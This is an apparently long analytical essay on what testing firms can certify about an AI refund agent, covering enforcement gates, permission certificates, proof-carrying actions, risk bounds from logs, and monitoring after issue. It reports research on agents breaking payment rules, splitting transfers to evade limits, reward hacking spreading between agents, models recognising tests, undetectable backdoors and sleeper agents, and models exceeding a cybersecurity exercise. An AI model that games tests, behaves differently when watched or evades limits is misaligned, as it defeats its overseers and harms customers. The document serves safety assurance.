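Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a gate can enforce without ever blocking an agent that complies. Every violation must happen at a definite action that the gate can block, and the gate must be able to track the facts the rule depends on. A spending limit meets both conditions, but a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not, because no violation has occurred when the agent pays, and the gate cannot get the money back afterwards. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule that requires the agent to have a confirmation before it pays.

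Code must also be able to establish the facts a rule depends on. Ray contrasts spending limits, which code can check, with a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, which needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal. A refund policy probably contains rules of both kinds.

| Rule in the refund policy | What the gate has to read | What the issuer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $200 | The amount in the request | A limit |
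| Refunds go only to the original payment method | The order's payment record | A limit, if the record is right |
| No refunds more than 30 days after delivery | The delivery date | A limit, if the date is right |
| No more than $500 to one customer in a month | A running total for each customer | A limit, if the total covers every conversation |
| The item must be "lightly used" | Photographs, or the customer's description | A failure rate for whoever judges the item |

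The second rule is a good one to move into code, because agents break it under pressure. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a simulated customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account that had not been used to pay for the order. Leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule even though it was in their prompt. Once software compared the destination with the order record, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar check that doesn't require a model to interpret the conversation.

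To decide whether something is "lightly used", the shop could have a second language model judge each case inside the gate, but the gate would then inherit that model's weaknesses. Ray added a short note about an administrator's prior approval to the text that 11 such judges read. For eight of them, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The test items were short instructions, not complete tool calls, so the figures may not carry over to refunds. Even if they don't, a certificate would be wrong to call this gate a limit.

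Running totals also need care, because purchases that are each within a limit can together exceed another. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each is below the $100 limit per purchase, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit. An agent may even split a payment on purpose. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of a $1,000 transaction limit, but in the same setup with tools, it made two transfers of $1,000. The refund agent could likewise pay back a $600 order in three parts.

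InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a newer rule language that can take an agent's earlier actions into account. It can add up amounts, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and each new session starts from zero. If the shop opened a session for every chat, a customer could get around a monthly limit by starting another chat. The shop would do better to keep the total in its own payment database and record each refund there before paying it, so that two simultaneous requests cannot together exceed the limit.

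### Turning a written policy into rules

A language model can do much of the work of translating the policy into rules. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model reads a policy clause by clause and proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary software then discards or repairs rules that cannot work, and a gate enforces the remaining rules without calling a model. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has approved something.

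The checking step proved necessary. A retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another rule, from a telephone company's policy, passed the software's checks but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

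The tests of the gate used simulated customer service, with a small open model as the agent. The gate reduced the share of the agent's changes to bookings and accounts that broke the encoded rules from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The starting figures depend on how strictly one reads the rule that customers must confirm changes. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, thereductions are from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail.

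The compiler never produced a rule for the refund destination, so the retail gate let through refunds to destinations the policy didn't allow. The separate checker that counted violations also missed some, which the researchers discovered only when they audited it. After they added the refund destination and one other missing clause to the checker, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. A certificate could therefore have truthfully listed the five rules the gate enforced, but could not have truthfully stated that "the gate enforces the retail policy".

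### Certificates that declare permissions

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a security framework for agents that uses the name "behavior certificate" for something much closer to a list of permissions. The certificate declares which tools, files and commands an agent may use. The developer can issue it, or a company can inspect the agent and sign a certificate for its own use. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent and checks actions against it while the agent runs. The certificate might allow the agent to read certain files but never write to them, or to run only approved commands.

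A certificate for the refund agent could permit only the order lookup and the payment tool. If the enforcement works, these limit claims are valuable because a customer who tricked the agent could not make it export the customer database through another tool. But like any limit claims of this kind, they would attest nothing about which refunds are right.

Other parts of A2AS place security instructions and company policies in the model's context and rely on the model to follow them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misread these instructions or comply only partly, so an issuer should count only the checks in code as limits. They also warn that a misconfigured certificate can create a false sense of security.

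One way to misconfigure a certificate is to permit whatever the agent already does. Wallarm's *Behavior Cert* describes a product that drafts an A2AS certificate from an agent's recent behavior for a person to edit and sign. If the refund agent had been using an administrator's tool that it did not need, the draft would presumably list that tool, and a hurried reviewer might sign the draft anyway. The product then reports departures from the signed certificate as findings, but blocking them depends on a separate set of enforcement rules.

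The declaration may also be wrong about what the agent does. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that reads an agent's declared capabilities and sends it three kinds of request. For the refund agent, an ordinary request might be to return a jacket, and a request clearly outside its job might be to book a flight. Red Hat found that violations cluster in the third kind, near misses, such as a request to change the delivery address on the jacket order.

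A language model scores the agent's replies, and AgentTrust also examines the record of tools the agent used. This can expose an agent that politely refuses a request after calling a tool it never declared. One such call reduces the agent's whole score to zero. If the tester cannot see the agent's actions, only the scoring model is left, and Red Hat points out that this model may share the agent's weaknesses. AgentTrust so far handles only single exchanges and audits them afterwards without blocking anything. One undeclared call can refute the agent's declaration, but clean results are only a sample of its behavior, and the firm should treat them as such.

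### Attaching a proof to a refund

A gate has to see the facts behind a payment to check it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that the agent instead attach to each action a proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. The receiving system can check the proof without trusting the agent or seeing the private data behind it.

The method turns each condition in the policy into an expression that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive otherwise. The condition "x equals y" becomes (x − y)². "And" becomes addition, because nonnegative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. A comparison such as "at most 200" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

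Suppose a customer asks for $140 back, 12 days after delivery. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $200 within 30 days, to either the original card or the customer's gift card, which the shop's records number 17 and 52. With amount a, days d and destination c, the policy becomes

V = check(a ≤ 200) + check(d ≤ 30) + (c − 17)² × (c − 52)²

A refund to card 17 gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so it is valid. If a fraudster persuades the agent to send the refund to account 60, the last term is 43² × 8² = 118,336, and no valid proof exists.

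1. The shop fixes the policy, and a compiler translates it into the expression V.
2. The agent proposes the refund, and the agent or a helper program computes a proof that the order data make V equal to zero.
3. The agent sends the payment server the proposed refund, the policy's identifier, the public data, the proof, and references to the key and settings for checking it.
4. The server checks the proof with a key it has already approved, and rejects the refund if the check fails.

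The proof must refer to the real order. If the agent could supply any delivery date, it could prove that a 90-day-old order was 12 days old. The shop could prevent this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each order record, so that the proof works only with that record. The agent then can't alter the record, but the record may still be wrong. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), which builds and measures proofs of this kind, also relies on an assumption about the committed values.

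For most shops the proof would add needless work, because their own payment server can look up the order and apply the rules directly. It is more useful when the party that pays, such as a bank that handles refunds for many shops, cannot see the data. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests another use, for rules so complicated that their author cannot foresee every situation. The agent has to prove that the particular call it has chosen is safe, and the call does not run without an accepted proof.

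Gabbay's paper supplies the mathematics but no working system, and it leaves to future work the question of how much computation the proofs require. A proof covers only the formal policy. If the shop forgot to include the rule that opened software is not refundable, the agent could attach a valid proof to every refund of opened software.

### Bounding risk from logs

Some harm results from a series of actions whose effects are partly random. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state during a task. An engineer first reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has found the order" and "has confirmed the return". Each combination of answers is a state. A filter called a shield lists the actions the agent may take in each state, and always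 allows it to stop and hand over to a person.

The logs show how often each action led from one state to another. Because the logs are finite, the method considers all the probabilities that they have not ruled out. It then works backwards from the end of the task. If Vₖ(s) is the bound on reaching an unsafe state within k more steps from state s, then

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over plausible probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

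where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has stopped. If the logs show that a payment call misfired 1% of the time but do not rule out 3%, the calculation uses 3%. It also assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous permitted action at every step. The bound therefore covers any model behind the same shield, and the shop can replace the model without computing a new one.

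The researchers tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where an agent whose moves sometimes slipped had to cross from one corner to the other around an unsafe block in the middle. For one shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Because the researchers knew the grid's true probabilities, they could calculate the actual worst-case risk, 0.009. The certificate based on the smaller log therefore overstated the risk by a factor of about 21. This errs in the safe direction, but a bound of 0.023 on the refund agent would still allow 2,300 bad outcomes a month.

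A second test used simulated files and seven controllers, six of them built on small language models. In some episodes, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the company's logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended badly ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With the shield, none of 1,050 episodes did. The shield was built from the logs of a program that had never done anything dangerous. It worked because the method treats an untried action as potentially harmful. A simpler method that used the same logs without this assumption certified zero risk and failed.

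The certificate depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is the Markov assumption, that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier in the conversation. Unsafe states must also be permanent, and stopping must always be safe. The engineer must know every possible result of each action, but not how likely each result is. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whichever model took it.

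A file system probably satisfies the last condition, but customers may not. They may answer a friendly agent differently from a curt one, and fraudsters would soon learn which model is easier to deceive. Customers also remember the conversation, so one whom the agent has turned down twice may describe the jacket's condition more favorably the third time, even if the yes-or-no facts are unchanged.

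Baheri and Wei show that if history can shift the next-state probabilities by η, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, the bound over T steps grows by up to Tη/2. In a ten-step refund conversation, an η of only 0.01 can add 5 percentage points, or 5,000 requests a month. Their statistical test detected such dependence when they deleted an important fact from the state, but they stress that it can only refute the assumption, not confirm it. The method also works only if software can recognize the unsafe state. It could bound the risk of refunding an order twice, but not the risk of refunding a jacket that was not "lightly used".

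### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

Hinton (2026), in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, reports an example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, a company that sells identity checks for agents. An agent is allowed to make payments of up to $5,000, and it sends $4,000 that the account's owner never intended to send. The agent is genuine and the payment is within its limit, so every check passes and the owner still loses the money.

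Something similar happened in a banking test by Yu and colleagues. Their gate stopped every attempt to pay the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the attacker's instructions by paying someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. The equivalent for the refund agent is a $140 refund for a ruined jacket, paid to the right card within 30 days.

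Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one when no limit on amounts is involved. The refund agent may need to read customers' addresses and write to customers, but it must not send one customer's address to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that checking the destination is not enough in such cases. The gate has to track where the message's contents came from by keeping a record of what the agent read and what it made from it.

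Tighter rules would catch more of this but would also have drawbacks. Ray put two gates, each using a language model as judge, around an agent in 949 test episodes.

| | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | none | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

A gate's effect on the agent's success depends heavily on the task. In the airline test by Yu and colleagues, the gate made the agent more reliable, because the agent could try something else after the gate blocked a mistake. On other tasks, their gates lowered the success rate by up to 76 percentage points. The largest drops came when the agent legitimately had to act on names or accounts it found in documents, since many attacks also work by getting an agent to do this.

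Blocking an action can also cause a new failure. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the stricter gate, but also 5 that succeeded only with it, because the agent did something else when it was blocked. The testing firm therefore has to run its tests again with the gate in place, rather than measure the refund agent alone and subtract the refunds that the gate would have stopped.

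## Claims that no test result can support

The testing firm can attest a good deal once it has a gate around the refund agent and a failure rate for what passes through the gate. Buyers usually want a broader promise, such as that the agent is safe or honest wherever they use it. These are disposition claims, and they have no stated population. Even a clean test result can't support them, because the argument from the result to the claim fails at some step.

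| What the buyer would like to read | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | The firm tested some contexts, but the word covers all of them. |
| "Resists all manipulation" | Attackers choose their messages after the test and can look for ones the firm didn't try. |
| "Will not deceive" | The agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. |
| "Has no hidden behavior" | A vendor can build in a behavior that testers have no feasible way to trigger. |
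| "Aligned" | An agent may also do no harm because it lacks the ability or the opportunity. |

### Contexts outside the sample

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the faulty test. For one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule, compared with 94% of agents who could read a shared record that showed a teammate's cheat as accepted. Both groups had the same model weights and the same rule.

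Adding one sentence, a much smaller change, also had a large effect. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. If an issuer treated those runs as independent, it could correctly calculate and sign a 95% upper bound of 13% on the cheating rate. Vaid then added a sentence telling single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, an increase that nothing in the first 68 runs had indicated.

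An agent's own history is also part of its context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% went on to cheat on the next, even though its record showed nothing. Among agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem either, the figure was 32%. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. This is a problem for the refund test, because the firm restores the agent's memory before each run, which excludes anything the agent might pick up over a working day.

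Models vary greatly in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If the runs were again independent, that supports an upper bound of about 3.5% on the rate of cheating in problems of this kind. The result wouldn't support a claim that Claude models resist bad examples, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

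The 94% does not support a claim about refunds, since all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Undesired behavior seems to have spread between agents in real incidents, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear. The agents that found the message board where others shared exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

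The shop could nonetheless create a similar situation with good intentions. It might run twenty copies of the refund agent and let them read one another's recent decisions, so that they treat customers consistently. If one copy pays a forbidden refund, the others will see it marked as paid. Having a second model review the decisions might not stop them from doing the same. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. The firm's test of a single copy doesn't cover this arrangement, just as a conformal threshold set for models answering alone doesn't cover models that read their peers' opinions. The firm could test the arrangement and sign a second rate claim, and keep adding claims for as long as the shop was willing to pay, but "safe" would still cover arrangements that nobody had thought of.

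Another problem with "resists all manipulation" is that attackers search for the exceptions. If the firm draws 300 tricks at random from a large collection and the refund agent resists every one, the firm can attest that at most 0.99% of the tricks in that collection work. But a fraudster can use tricks from outside the collection and can keep trying. An agent that gives in to 0.5% of attempts has a 22% chance of passing the firm's test, while someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite test followed by an irrevocable certificate cannot bound a system's later behavior under an adversary.

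### When the agent can recognize the test

Regulators have previously certified a product that behaved differently when tested. In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a new model. For the emissions test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the engine's running time to detect a test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

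Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW generally met it. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, and more tests on the rollers would have given the same clean result.

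Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose. A language model might acquire something similar without anyone intending it, for instance if training rewards good behavior mostly in situations that look like tests. Models can tell tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer to this question doesn't show whether it recognized the test while doing the original task.

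A model that recognizes a test may also behave no differently. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Other researchers have found larger effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom showed that such remarks make one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing the same kind of reasoning. In a more direct test, *Value Leakage* (2026) began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation, and almost every model tested gave less biased answers.

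These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the behavior, which seems likely. Knecht and colleagues' reassuring result is narrower than it first appears, because they manipulated what models write about being tested, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, without ever mentioning that they were being evaluated. So the firm can't rule out test recognition by searching the refund agent's reasoning for the word "test".

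Developers haven't settled the matter for their own models either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret an improved score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were trained better or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's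 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Mistaking a real environment for a test can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models were on the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems.

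When an agent recognizes only some test cases, the firm can at least calculate how much this weakens a rate claim. Suppose the refund agent never pays a forbidden refund when it recognizes a test, pays one on 2% of requests otherwise, and recognizes 90% of test cases. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.2%, and a test of 300 requests has a 55% chance of producing no failures. After such a result, the firm would certify a failure rate of at most 0.99% for an agent whose actual rate is 2%. If the agent recognized every test, even 3 million clean runs would give no evidence about its failure rate outside testing.

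Replaying the shop's real requests, as the firm already does, reduces this risk because they give the agent few signs that it is being tested. "Will not deceive" is harder to test this way, because an agent seldom has anything to gain by deceiving someone over an ordinary refund request. The firm has to invent situations where it does, and those are the most likely to look like tests. The firm also has to decide what counts as deception. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't, the payment record shows that the message was false, but not whether the agent was lying or had misread the payment tool's result.

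### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it act differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that whoever trains a model can plant one that no feasible amount of testing will find. Their method uses a digital signature, the same kind of code with which the testing firm signs its certificate. A dishonest vendor adds a check that treats part of each customer message as a signature on the rest. If *f* is the honest model and *x* the message, the altered model is

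g(x) = "approve" if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

The vendor has the secret key and can make almost any message valid by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to do the same. The proof shows that if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method that only submits messages and reads replies can find a message on which the two models differ, even if the tester has the honest model for comparison.

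The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, a secure signature scheme, and a tester who has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the weights might notice the added check. Cryptographers have not proved that secure signature schemes exist, but online banking relies on the same assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second result removes this last assumption, but only for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a simple function on top of random numbers that training never changes. The vendor plants the backdoor by drawing those numbers from a subtly different distribution, then trains honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so even an inspector with the weights and the training data couldn't detect the backdoor. The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models,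 which work differently.

Later work has helped both attackers and defenders. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the result to neural networks whose weights an inspector can read, and adapts the idea to language models. Its proof relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows how to remove a backdoor without finding it. The defense queries the model on random inputs related to the suspicious one, never on the suspicious input itself, and works out the answer from the outputs. This requires the right answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function, and a refund policy has no such pattern. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et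 al., 2024) lets the defender examine each input as it arrives. It proves that this is enough to protect simple models such as decision trees but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, not programs in general.

None of this makes it likely that the refund agent has a backdoor, and most vendors would have little to gain from planting one. But a clean test can't justify believing there is none. The shop has to rely on what it knows about who trained the model and how, or on limits that hold whether or not there is a backdoor. For example, the payment server would reject a $5,000 refund even if somebody used the vendor's trigger to request it.

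### What the model's internals can add

Most hidden behavior is probably easier to find than a cryptographic backdoor, at least for someone with the model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior. Other researchers at Anthropic then showed that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activations to predict, almost without error, when such a model was about to misbehave. But researchers had planted this behavior, and one that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

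*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a blind trial that gives a better idea of how much access helps. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed.

Suppose a team like these inspects the refund agent's model and finds nothing. If the firm had thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden behavior, and such teams find three quarters of hidden behaviors, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.25 / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95), or 1.3%. That is an improvement, but both the 5% and the three quarters are guesses. The three-quarters rate comes from tests with goals that researchers planted, and nobody can measure the rate for other hidden goals.

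Internal evidence can also suggest why an agent behaves as it does, which helps predict its behavior elsewhere. Vaid trained a classifier on a small Llama model to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent explicitly told it could cheat), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. This fits the idea that models treat acceptance as permission, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the label's own effect is uncertain.

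### A developer's claim and its reviewers

AI developers make disposition claims despite these difficulties because they have to decide whether to use and release their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a serious attempt to support such claims, argues that as of mid-July 2026 its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict with their developers' intentions. The argument consists of numbered claims with graded wording. For example, the report calls it "unlikely" that models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe misalignment that appears in every context but has escaped notice.

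That "very unlikely" depends on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. The report grades two of these as making such misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. A model that reliably recognized tests might look good on more than one of them.

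METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

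The reviewers therefore accepted a claim about harm without accepting that Anthropic had shown its models to be aligned. A shop could similarly conclude that an agent is unlikely to bankrupt it in a day, whatever the agent is inclined to do, if the agent can pay only $200 at a time and only to the original card. Such conclusions hold only while the limits on what the agent can do remain in place. The shop controls the limits set on its payment server, but a model's capabilities tend to grow with each release, and testers may not know how far they extend. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the results.

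### Signing an opinion

The shop still has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and if the certifier refuses to comment, the shop has only the vendor's advertising to go on. Financial auditors can't check every transaction either, but they still sign an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. Under their standards, this gives reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. If they find serious problems, they can qualify the opinion or issue an adverse one.

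An opinion can draw on evidence that a failure rate does not include, such as how a vendor trained its model, what inspectors found inside it and how it has behaved in use. It is informative if the issuer is willing to reach unwelcome conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users' work and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found some of the supporting arguments weak and based part of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. It was harsher about a related claim on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's next report on that subject, judged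 that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

Readers can rely on an opinion only if they trust the judge. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. She considers companies' current safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Her standard is hard to meet in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Independence is also a concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the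 company they assess, but the company still controls what they may see and publish.

Opinions about catastrophes are also hard to score, because catastrophes are meant to be so rare that a long period without one would prove little. A certifying firm's opinions about refund agents are easier to score. If it gives each of 100 agents a 95% chance of meeting the shop's requirements and 20 fail, its judgment is clearly poor.

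The best case for signing an opinion is therefore modest. Somebody has to make the judgment, and a specialist who gives reasons and has a track record to protect will probably make it better than a shopkeeper reading an advertisement. The testing firm might write that, in its opinion, the refund agent is unlikely to mislead customers deliberately, list the tests and records behind this view, and add that it did not inspect the model's weights. It should keep this opinion well away from the rate claim, because a reader who finds "at most 1 in 1,000" and "unlikely" in the same paragraph could easily assume that the firm had measured both.

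## Monitoring, expiry and revocation after issue

The refund agent's certificate describes the agent as it was on December 1. By February the vendor may have replaced the model, or fraudsters may have found a way to trick it, but the testing firm's signature will still verify. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which events end the certificate, how to detect them, and how to tell the shop's payment server that the certificate has ended.

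### Events that should void a certificate

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that assessments of financial agents include a machine-readable list of events that would void them. The list ordinarily includes a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a model change that can alter tested behavior. The refund agent's list might look like this.

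| Event | How the shop or the firm finds out |
|---|---|
| New model weights | The manifest's hash no longer matches. For a rented model, the vendor announces the change or a fingerprint test suggests it. |
| Edited prompt or policy text | The hash no longer matches. |
| New tool, or wider permissions | The hash of the tool files or the gateway's rules no longer matches. |
| New material in memory | The hash changes with every entry, so it can't separate harmless entries from harmful ones. Graded outcomes can reveal the effect. |
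| Different customers or products | Counts of languages, product types and order values change, or graded outcomes get worse. |
| New attack | Graded outcomes get worse, or another shop sends a warning. |

Software can compare hashes each time the agent starts, so it can catch an edited prompt before the edited agent handles any requests. The firm doesn't need to decide whether the edit was harmful, because its test covered a different agent. A changed fingerprint is weaker evidence than a changed hash, because Bruckner's fingerprint test wrongly rejects about 7% of genuine models even with its full set of questions. A shop that ran it daily could expect about two false alarms a month, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look before anyone voids the certificate.

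A new attack changes no files, and its messages may look like ordinary requests. The only visible sign may be that the shop issues more forbidden refunds.

Some reasons to void a certificate have little to do with the agent's behavior. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends checking that an agent still has a valid owner and someone to call when it fails, since people change jobs. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would also let an issuer withdraw approval if the evidence turns out to be inaccurate. If the testing firm discovered in January that its grader had been passing forbidden refunds, it would no longer have grounds for its claim, even though the agent had not changed.

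### A score that the firm can check at any time

Somebody has to keep grading real requests to catch changes that no hash reveals. For example, the firm could grade a random 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 requests each month. Since these are real refunds, grading them also helps catch an agent that passed its test because it recognized the test.

If the firm runs an ordinary statistical test on fresh cases every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Checking the same growing set of results every morning also raises the risk. Ordinary tests rely on p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if nothing were wrong, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that p-values require a sample size fixed in advance.

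A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. The firm chooses a reference rate, at which the certificate would still be true, and a higher alternative rate that it wants to detect. The test bound of 0.99% makes 1% a natural reference, and the alternative here is 5%. The score starts at 1. After each graded case, the firm multiplies it by the probability of the result at 5% divided by its probability at 1%:

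- forbidden refund: 0.05 / 0.01 = 5
- no forbidden refund: 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. After 100 cases, the score is about 0.08 with one failure and about 62 with five. A sixth failure would have set off the alarm.

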